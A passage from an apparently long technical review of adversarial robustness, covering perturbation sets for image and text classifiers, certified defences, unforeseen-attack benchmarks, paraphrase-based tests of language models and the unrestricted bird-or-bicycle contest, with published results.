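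A union of attack types also leaves out mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined weaker noise with a smaller rotation and shift, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the union to 56.0% against the mixture on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and someone still has to think of each type in advance.

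### Measuring distance as people see it

Another approach is to replace the norm with a distance that matches human judgement. Ideally, every image would be closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With this distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

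An imperfect distance may still be useful. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, which feeds two images into a neural network and measures how much its internal activations differ. To check LPIPS against human vision, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

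They then trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against attacks within an LPIPS limit. They tested the networks on five other kinds of attack: two bounded by norm balls, changes to JPEG data, warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Against all five attacks | Against the strongest LPIPS attack |
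|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Per-value limit | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| L2 limit | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS limit | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

LPIPS training more than doubled the best previous accuracy against all five attacks without training on any of them. On CIFAR-10, it reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on all four, and took about a quarter of the time to train. This is good evidence that a better-chosen set of allowed changes can protect against changes its designer didn't list.

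The protection is still weak. Laidlaw and colleagues' network misclassifies two thirds of the ImageNet-100 images under at least one of the five attacks, and the last column shows that it fails almost completely against an attack about as visible as the others. It is also 16.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than a network with ordinary training.

An LPIPS limit is also meant to include only changes people can't see. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see but doesn't change what the sign means, so it could fall outside the limit however accurately LPIPS measures perceptual distance.

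### Learning the set from examples

Some changes are easy to collect but hard to describe mathematically. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, trained a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. The generator g takes an original x and a list of numbers z, and outputs an altered version of x. Varying z might turn a foggy picture gradually into a blurred one and then a pixelated one. The learned perturbation set is

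U(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

which contains every image that the generator can make from x while z stays within a distance ε of zero. This is a norm ball again, but around the list of numbers that controls the alteration instead of the pixels. Existing methods such as adversarial training and randomized smoothing then work almost unchanged.

Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of severe blur, weather effect and digital distortion. They set ε so that the learned set, a ball of radius ε, covered half of the encoded examples, then searched it for the most damaging alteration of each image. Against this attack, an ordinary network was 17.8% accurate, one trained on the corrupted images without adversarial search was 37.2% accurate, and one trained adversarially with the learned set was 66.1% accurate. At a larger radius, accuracy was 55.6% with adversarial training and 17.8%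 with training on the corrupted images alone.

The adversarially trained network was only slightly less accurate on unaltered images, labelling 94.6% correctly compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. On three kinds of corruption that were missing from the training data, it was 89.9% accurate, compared with 68.1% for the ordinary network. However, these were fixed corruptions rather than attacks, and the 66.1% figure comes from attacks within the same set that the network trained on.

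The method also worked on a less artificial problem. Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify the materials in photographs of about 1,000 scenes under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst lighting in the learned set from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under the lighting conditions in the data from 45.2% to 41.7%.

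The main difficulty is collecting the pairs. Someone can photograph the same room under different lights, but it would be much harder to collect matching pairs for every disguise a person might wear. The quality checks are also incomplete. Wong and Kolter measure whether the learned set contains something close to each real altered image and whether it makes such images likely. Neither measure uses human judgments of whether every image in the set still fits its original label. A learned set could therefore include images whose meaning has changed, just as a norm ball can.

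Wong and Kolter present their work as a way to get robustness without a predefined perturbation set. Nobody has to write a formula for the set, so in that sense it isn't predefined. But they do learn the set before they train the classifier, and whoever chooses the pairs and ε decides what it contains. The method reading still holds if it allows people to specify a set by example.

### Testing on unforeseen attacks

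It may be easier to test for unexpected changes than to define them all. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) builds a test from six attacks that defenders are supposed to leave out of training. One uses an L1 limit, and the others warp the picture, alter its JPEG data, or add fog, snow or a textured pattern. A program optimises each alteration to cause mistakes. The optimised snow was lighter than heavy random snow but caused more mistakes.

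For each attack, they measure a network's accuracy at six strengths and compare it with the best accuracy that networks trained against that same attack achieve:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies)

The table shows what happened when Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks with increasing limits on the change to each pixel value. If a network averages 30% on an attack and the specially trained networks average 60%, its score for that attack is 50. The final result is the average score over the six attacks.

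| Training limit, on a scale from 0 to 255 | Accuracy without an attack | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, training on one attack also helped against unforeseen ones. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 increased the score on the training attack by 17 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by almost five. Someone who tested only the training attack would therefore have chosen the network that did worse against unforeseen attacks.

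Training with an L2 limit gave a better average score, 50.7. Training on both norms together took twice as much computing power and reached 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised another network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. AugMix is much less effective than adversarial training here, but it needs no attack program or perturbation limit.

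Laidlaw and colleagues' results support part of this ranking. On ImageNet-100, they also found that L2 training protected networks better than training with a per-value limit against attacks not used in training, with an average accuracy of 31.5% compared with 11.3%. Because a different team chose the attacks, this agreement is modest evidence against the measurement reading, the view that nobody can measure robustness without a threat model. However, both teams used warping and JPEG attacks, so their tests were not independent, and both limited the strength of each attack.

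Later tests with more attacks are less encouraging. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. Talluri also reports that new attacks have reversed the order of models on leaderboards. In his own 2026 tests of leading CIFAR-10 models across several types of image change, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 percentage points below average accuracy.

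A defender could also keep updating a model as new attacks appear. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested one such method on more than 100 combinations of attacks and found that it helped models stay robust to earlier attacks. Talluri notes that the method gives no guarantee against types of attack the model wasn't trained on, so each new type may succeed until the defender has seen it.

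## Rewordings as a perturbation set for text

Nobody can see the changes to an image within a small norm ball, but text has no equivalent because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts can always be told apart. Even a small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

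Morris and colleagues describe four limits that could replace invisibility: an attacker might have to keep the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, or avoid looking suspicious. In Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious. Even a change that keeps the meaning can alter the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" does when a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

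To turn these limits into perturbation sets, researchers have listed permitted synonyms, capped the number of edits, or asked a model to approve paraphrases.

### Lists of synonyms

Suppose ten words in a review are replaceable, each with five listed substitutes. Each of those positions can hold the original word or a substitute, so U(x) contains 6^10, or 60,466,176, versions of the review. Real sets can be far larger. The IMDB film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of 10^31 versions each.

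They built their lists from word vectors, which represent each word as a series of numbers, with similar numbers for related words. Each word's list contained up to eight of its nearest neighbours, and the vectors were adjusted to keep words with opposite meanings apart. At test time, they also used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence too improbable.

An earlier attack, which Morris and colleagues call GeneticAttack, could replace the same word several times, so the word's meaning could drift. Jia and colleagues allowed only replacements that were neighbours of the original word. They found that if neighbours of neighbours, and so on, also counted as synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words would form one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

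### Covering every combination at once

No attack can try 10^31 versions, but interval bound propagation covers them all in one calculation. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. For example, suppose a review contains "great", the permitted substitutes are "good" and "fine", and each word vector has only two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number | Twice the first minus the second |
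|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first number lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, its output is at most 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 and at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. None of the three words produces 0.7, because none has both the first number of "fine" and the second number of "good". The interval is slightly too wide, but it includes the output for each of the three words.

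The program does this for every word in the review and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. If the network averages ten words, the program averages ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds rather than working through 60 million combinations. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case the final intervals allow, the classifier is right on every version in the set. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the worst case may not correspond to any real sentence.

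The intervals can get wider with each layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep them narrow. They minimised

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (highest loss the intervals allow)

where κ is a weight that rises from 0 during training. The networks also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fitted into tighter intervals. Without that step, certified accuracy on film reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

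The table shows results for IMDB reviews and for SNLI, a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack searches by repeatedly altering and recombining promising versions of a text.

| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, with intervals | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
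| SNLI, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, with intervals | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the networks trained with intervals, those figures differ by at most 2.3 points, so a stronger attack could make little difference. Networks trained on randomly chosen substitutions did much worse, with only 35.2% accuracy under attack on IMDB. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

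*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to character substitutions. Both projects used fairly small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals became too wide to be useful on BERT, a deeper language model, because their width grows exponentially with the number of layers.

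### Limits on the number of edits

A synonym certificate doesn't cover an attacker who adds or removes a word. An alternative is to limit edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. This limit needs no list of synonyms, but standard interval bounds can't handle it because they require a fixed-length input.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, adapted randomized smoothing to this problem. Instead of adding noise to the copies before the vote, their program deletes each element of each copy with probability q. If an attacker makes r edits, there is a probability of at least q^r that the deletions remove every trace of them. What remains could then equally have come from the original. If the winning class had a share p of the vote on the original, its share after the attack is therefore at least

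p − 1 + q^r

With two classes, the answer can't change while the guaranteed share is above one half. For example, if q is 0.9 and p is 0.95, that share is 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so the certificate covers up to five edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware. When they deleted 99.5% of the bytes in each copy, their detector was 96.5% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 98.9% for an unprotected detector. The median certificate covered 137 byte edits, or about 0.06% of a file. But four of the six published attacks they tried produced files well outside the certified distance.

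Certificates for ordinary text cover only a few words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certified a median of two word edits on IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, and eight on news articles, which average 385. TextFooler replaced three words in the review about "impossibly contrived situations," so a two-word certificate wouldn't have covered the change.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) proved robustness to single-character edits without random sampling. A news classifier with 74.8% clean accuracy had 38.8% certified accuracy against one edit and 13.9% against two. When they tested every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, its true robust accuracy was 62.1%. Much of the drop from 74.8% to 38.8% therefore came from the limits of the proof rather than the classifier. The method doesn't cover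 transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. In the RS-Del paper's example, "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one edit apart, so a sentiment classifier with a one-edit certificate for the first sentence must give the wrong answer to the second. An attacker who rewrites an entire review in different words may keep its meaning but go far beyond any certified distance.

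### Human checks of meaning

Synonym lists are supposed to avoid changes like "likes" to "hates". Morris and colleagues checked whether they do, using two attacks: TextFooler, and GeneticAttack, the one whose substitution rules Jia and colleagues had adapted. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw both versions side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree") to count the meaning as preserved. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

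The wording of the question put to judges matters. Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, asked two judges per task whether the texts were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs.

One film review in their sample praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also call the new version negative, but the attack counted as a success because the original label was positive. A certified classifier would have to keep the original label, as with the altered 3 that people read as a 5.

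Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits by requiring substitute words and whole sentences to be more similar to the originals and by adding a grammar checker. Average ratings on three review datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%, so most of the original successes had depended on loose limits. But the stricter limits may also exclude valid rewordings, so the low success rate doesn't show that BERT could withstand every paraphrase.

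The ratings have limitations too. On average, only about half of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale. The workers also saw only successful attacks, which probably change the meaning more often than the permitted set as a whole. Because Jia and colleagues banned repeated substitutions, GeneticAttack's score of 2.70 doesn't apply directly to their lists.

### Paraphrases approved by a model

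Recent work on language models uses both rules and model judgements. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified answers from ChatGPT-3.5 against a limited number of word substitutions. On average, the certificates covered substitutions of 1.58 words in film-review sentences, 3.51 in news and 1.16 in arithmetic problems.

The certified set is defined by a rule that counts changed words. But a language model first removes the words it ranks as least important, and the certificate applies only to the shortened text. BERT also helps filter the reworded copies used in the vote. The count still doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "three" to "four" in an arithmetic problem changes only one word, but it usually changes the correct answer.

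Studies of whole-sentence paraphrases more often use a model to decide which paraphrases belong in the set. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite factual and mathematical questions. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini labeled it as asking for exactly the same information as the original and a second model classified each version as implying the other. They then tested 13 language models, including GPT-4.1-mini.

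Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but it changed the results on many individual questions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across all wordings. But for 13.9% of the questions, the most common result differed from the original one, for example by being incorrect when the original was correct. Across all models and datasets, this share was as high as 23%.

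These paraphrases weren't designed to cause errors, so an attacker might do more damage. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for altered inputs that allow a stated failure ratio. Such a guarantee is useful when the variation is random, but an attacker can search for the inputs that fail.

Faghih and colleagues checked about 1,250 paraphrases that models had approved, and people agreed with 92% to 98% of the approvals, depending on the dataset. An occasional bad paraphrase is unlikely to change the most common result, but it matters more if a model has to answer every version correctly. If each paraphrase has a 2% to 8% chance of being invalid, and the errors are independent, a set of five has a 10% to 34% chance of containing at least one invalid paraphrase. However, Faghih and colleagues repeated their validation with several stricter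 judges, and their conclusions held.

Other studies also rely on model judges. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests guard models, which label other models' responses as safe or unsafe. One language model writes the paraphrases used in the test, and another approves them. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions (0.2%) failed to preserve the necessary information. Human experts agreed with the judge 94% of the time on a sample. That is good agreement, but a 6% disagreement rate is too high to confirm an error rate as low as 0.2%.

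Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same meaning. *SPARTA* (2025) found that the usual definition of a paraphrase was too broad for a model to apply reliably. It rewrote the judge's instructions, accepted only paraphrases with the top score, and added a fixed rule against changes to capitalisation or final punctuation. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asked for two terms used to describe weather. A model rewrote the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both human reviewers objected that the new version was no longer two terms.

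If a model judge J defines the permitted paraphrases, the perturbation set is

U(x) = { z : J decides that z means the same as x }

and it inherits J's errors. Suppose J approves 1,000 paraphrases, 20 of which have actually changed meaning. A language model that answers those 20 correctly will be marked wrong. If it also makes 200 real errors on the other 980, about 9% of its recorded failures are false. If a better model makes only 10 real errors, two thirds of its recorded failures are false. The same judge therefore becomes less adequate as the models it tests improve.

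An attacker who searches for failures can make this worse. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a paraphrase generator using feedback from a question-answering model, and counts a failure only when a paraphrase is judged equivalent and the answer is wrong. The generator could succeed by finding a real weakness in the question-answering model or by changing the meaning in a way the judge misses, and the failure count wouldn't distinguish between the two. The judge can also reject valid paraphrases, so the model's errors on them aren't counted. Two teams that use different judges are therefore testing against different perturbation sets, even if both say that the attacker may use any paraphrase.

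## Adversarial examples without a perturbation limit

Norm balls, synonym lists and approved paraphrases all specify which inputs an attacker may submit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no such limit. Attackers could submit any picture, and a defence would fail if it confidently mislabelled one whose label was obvious to people. If this definition works, robustness can be defined without a perturbation set.

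### The bird-or-bicycle contest

The defender builds a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can do it reliably with any picture, ordinary classifiers can get a perfect score on normal test images, and it is too hard for a program written without machine learning.

Attackers receive the complete model, including its training code. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest that attackers could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine several pictures or use an image generator. At least three people then label each submission, which counts only if they all answer that it definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely doesn't show the other. The defence fails if the model confidently misclassifies even one such picture.

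A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules limit abstention on ordinary pictures. A defence may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of bird and bicycle photographs and must label the rest correctly, but it may abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures. The photographs must be private because a defender who had them could write a program that recognised them and abstained on everything else.

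Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days after the organisers offered a reward for breaking it. The other half would go to attackers, and each team could make ten submissions a day. Before paying the winning defender, the organisers would check every picture the labellers had rejected.

### What replaced the perturbation set

The contest uses a simple task and human labellers, instead of a perturbation set, to exclude inputs that have no right answer and to supply the answer for the rest. Random noise and a bird riding a bicycle are both excluded, so they don't count against the defence.

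Allowing a classifier to abstain helps it handle borderline cases. Suppose an attacker gradually distorts a picture of a bird until people no longer agree on what it shows. A classifier that must answer "bird" or "bicycle" might switch to "bicycle" slightly too early, while the bird is still obvious. A classifier that can abstain can do so well before it would make that switch.

The labelling instructions still limit the input in some ways. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half the picture, fit entirely inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. Toys and drawings don't count, although photorealistic renderings do. An attacker therefore can't win with a sparrow on a distant branch, even if everyone can see that it is a bird. But attackers may use any picture that fits the description, and it doesn't have to stay close to an original.

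The contest still has a threat model, since the rules also specify what attackers know and that the defender moves first. It is therefore a counterexample only to the stronger form of the meaning reading, which requires a perturbation set. The contest is a crude measurement because a defence loses whether it fails on one picture in ten or one in a billion, and whether it survives for 90 days depends partly on how hard people try to break it.

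### The warm-up and its outcome

The organisers planned to open the contest once someone had beaten three fixed attacks. These consisted of 1,000 pictures altered within a per-pixel limit, 1,000 rotated or shifted pictures, and 100 pictures altered within an L2 limit. The project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these results, which count only the 80% of pictures on which each classifier was most confident:

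| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Rotation and shift | Per-pixel limit | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who can adapt. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with a sham defence that adds faint random noise to each picture and reports only 0 or 1 instead of a confidence score. The noise stops one norm-ball attack by constantly moving the boundary it tries to follow, and the 0-or-1 scores stop the other by hiding the small changes in confidence it uses to estimate gradients. Qin and Uesato also beat the rotation attack, which the sham defence can't stop, but that attack is fixed too.

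According to an April 2020 status report in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's result and preparing to launch the full contest. There is no sign that they ever launched it. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. The 90-day rule therefore seems never to have been used, and nobody knows whether any classifier would have survived it.

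### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack that suggests most classifiers would have failed quickly. In the test-set attack, the attacker doesn't alter anything. They submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If its error rate is r, the probability of finding at least one error in n independent pictures is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs 100 pictures on average, and 299 are enough to find an error with 95% probability.

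Norm-ball defences that reduce clean accuracy make this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of clean pictures, so an attacker would need 23 pictures for a 95% chance of finding an error. Their ordinary network misclassifies 4.8%, so the attacker would need 61.

Abstention helps because only confident mistakes count towards r. But even if a classifier made only one confident mistake in 10,000 pictures, an attacker who tried 29,956 pictures would have a 95% chance of finding one. The limit of ten submissions a day wouldn't prevent this, since attackers can search on their own copy of the model. The contest rules required defences to process at least one picture a minute on a specified graphics chip, and at that speed a single chip would get through them all in three weeks.

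Conversely, if attackers tried a million independently chosen pictures without finding a mistake, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about three in a million. Attackers can also do better than choosing pictures at random. Gilmer and colleagues cite work in which an attacker reliably found errors on an artificial dataset even when the error rate was below one in 100 million.

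Finding errors may not require expertise. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for mistakes by Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog. Its users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence should be presumed to make a system less secure if it increases ordinary errors. They also suggest reducing the total volume of inputs that cause errors.

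### Goodfellow's reply

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors in a subsection of his own. He argues that the frequency of errors on ordinary data matters most when nobody is attacking. Security can depend more on how easily attackers can find an error, whether they can repeat it, and whether it also works on other models. For example, the one-step attack behind the panda image produces one altered picture from each original. These pictures take up no volume in the space of all images, but an undefended classifier gets most of them wrong.

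Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers an attacker who finds one picture that the classifier gets wrong and then keeps submitting it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a 2% error rate and the attacker may submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker needs 50 pictures on average to find a mistake and can then repeat it 9,950 times, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. To keep this rate down to 5%, the classifier would have to classify about 9,500 pictures correctly before its first mistake, which requires an ordinary error rate of roughly 0.01%. Goodfellow thinks many tasks contain too much unavoidable ambiguity for any classifier to achieve this.

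Randomizing the model's answers doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can look for a picture that the model gets wrong more than half the time. Letting the model abstain doesn't solve it either, unless this removes every confident mistake. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and proposes models that keep changing while in use.

His simplest example is a classifier that stores every input and abstains if it receives the same one again. An attacker then can't raise the error rate above its ordinary level by repeating a mistake. Goodfellow accepts that the defence isn't practical. An attacker could add a little noise to each copy, or use a private copy of the model to find thousands of different mistakes in advance. The classifier would also abstain on innocent repeats, such as when two people ask a spam filter to check the same email.

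How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the application. Someone who tests patterned glasses against face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every failed attempt, so a low error rate is a deterrent. An attacker trying to get a fake image past a deepfake detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, then spread the one that passes. An error rate that protects the entrance could be useless for the detector. The perturbation set doesn't capture this difference, but a threat model can if it includes the number of attempts the attacker gets and the consequences of a failed one.

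Goodfellow expected the winner of the bird-or-bicycle contest would need to defend against repeated errors. But under the published rules, the first confident mistake ends the game. A changing model would help only if a mistake an attacker found on a private copy no longer worked when they submitted it.

### Generating pictures from scratch

An attacker can also use an image generator to search for errors. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x in the set

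{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

where O contains all images that look realistic to people, o(x) is the label people give, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives. The definition doesn't mention an original image or a distance.

Song and colleagues trained a generator that turns a class, such as the digit 3, and a list of random numbers into a picture of that class. They then adjust the numbers to minimise a score. The score is lower when the target classifier gets the picture wrong, when a separate classifier still recognises it as a 3, and when the numbers stay near a random starting point, which keeps the pictures varied.

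The generator can fail and produce something that isn't a 3, so Song and colleagues asked five paid online workers to label each picture. The workers could answer "N/A" if a picture didn't clearly belong to any class, and the majority vote decided the label. As a check, the workers also labelled ordinary MNIST digits, and the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers with certificates for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The certificates guaranteed that attacks within this limit could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues reported success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% for their attack, which had no perturbation limit. They also reported a success rate of 85.2% against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where the best published norm-ball attack had reached 10.4%. They note that the certificates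 are still valid, because the certificates apply to a different threat model.

These percentages aren't comparable, however. A norm-ball success rate is the share of test images for which the attacker can cause an error. In the tests of the certified classifiers, every generated picture already fooled the classifier, and the success rate was the share that people accepted as the intended digit, so this rate depends heavily on the quality of the generator. For the digit 1, people accepted only 48% of the pictures made for one classifier and 57% for the other. The experiment proves that many clear errors exist outside the norm ball, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

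Majority voting is also less strict than the contest's rule. Song and colleagues could count a picture as a success even if two of the five workers rejected it, but the bird-or-bicycle contest would have disqualified the same picture if a single labeller was unsure.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A competition that did take place set no fixed limit on perturbations, but its scoring partly restored one. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) report in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that around 100 teams altered photographs supplied by the organisers. In the early stages, an automatic score multiplied each team's success rate by two measures of image similarity, one of them based on LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. The organisers included the LPIPS measure to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures they had found online.

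In the final, five people compared each successful adversarial image with its original, voted on whether its meaning had changed, and rated its visual quality. An image scored nothing if the majority thought the meaning had changed, and otherwise up to one point depending on its quality. The winning team scored 2,210 points on 5,000 images. They searched for the smallest change per pixel that would fool the classifier, trying limits from 4 to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. Although the rules allowed any kind of alteration, a norm-ball attack won because the scoring rewarded resemblance to the original.

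### What people check in diffusion-based attacks

Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on unrestricted attacks and found that many had no human evaluation. Its own definition requires that people give the altered picture its original label, that the classifier give it a different one, and that the alteration not be noticeable. The last requirement is stricter than the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest, which would allow an obviously recoloured bicycle.

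To test this condition, Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people each rate 50 altered and 50 real photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They counted an attack as unnoticeable if the average ratings for altered and real photographs differed by no more than 0.2. All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained classifier.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
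|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Every attack failed, and even for AdvPP the gap between the two ratings was more than five times the permitted difference. Natural Color Fool was the most noticeable attack to people, but it came first in a combined ranking based on automatic measures of image quality. This is strong evidence against relying on such measures alone.

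The participants judged only whether a picture looked modified, so the study doesn't establish whether the attacked images still belonged to their original class. This limitation matters most for ACA, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as producing new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

Other human evaluations have the same gap. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), which introduced AdvPP, asked people to pick the modified photograph from each pair. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images as original or modified and called 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 91.5% of real ones. DiffAttack did much better in this test than in Fazlija and colleagues' study. The small sample may be one reason, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling an adversarially trained classifier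 may require more obvious changes.

Some papers don't use independent judges. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) relies on its researchers' own visual comparison. *NatADiff* (2025) uses automatic measures to compare its pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. A close statistical match doesn't guarantee that each picture still shows the intended object.

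*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a more relevant test. Clinical assessment found that a high proportion of the altered X-rays kept their diagnostic content. This test directly checks whether the correct label has changed, and it requires someone trained to identify that label.

Even when people agree on what a picture shows, they may disagree about whether the classifier is wrong. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a second, less prominent object to a picture so that the attack distorts the main subject less. In a blinded study, people still considered the original subject to be the main content. But in one version of the attack, the added object belongs to the class that the attacker wants the classifier to report, so a classifier that reports that class has named something in the picture. Jiang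 and colleagues count this as a successful attack because the main subject determines the correct label. The labellers in the bird-or-bicycle contest would have rejected a picture that showed both a bird and a bicycle.

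## Learning guarantees when the perturbation set is unknown or absent

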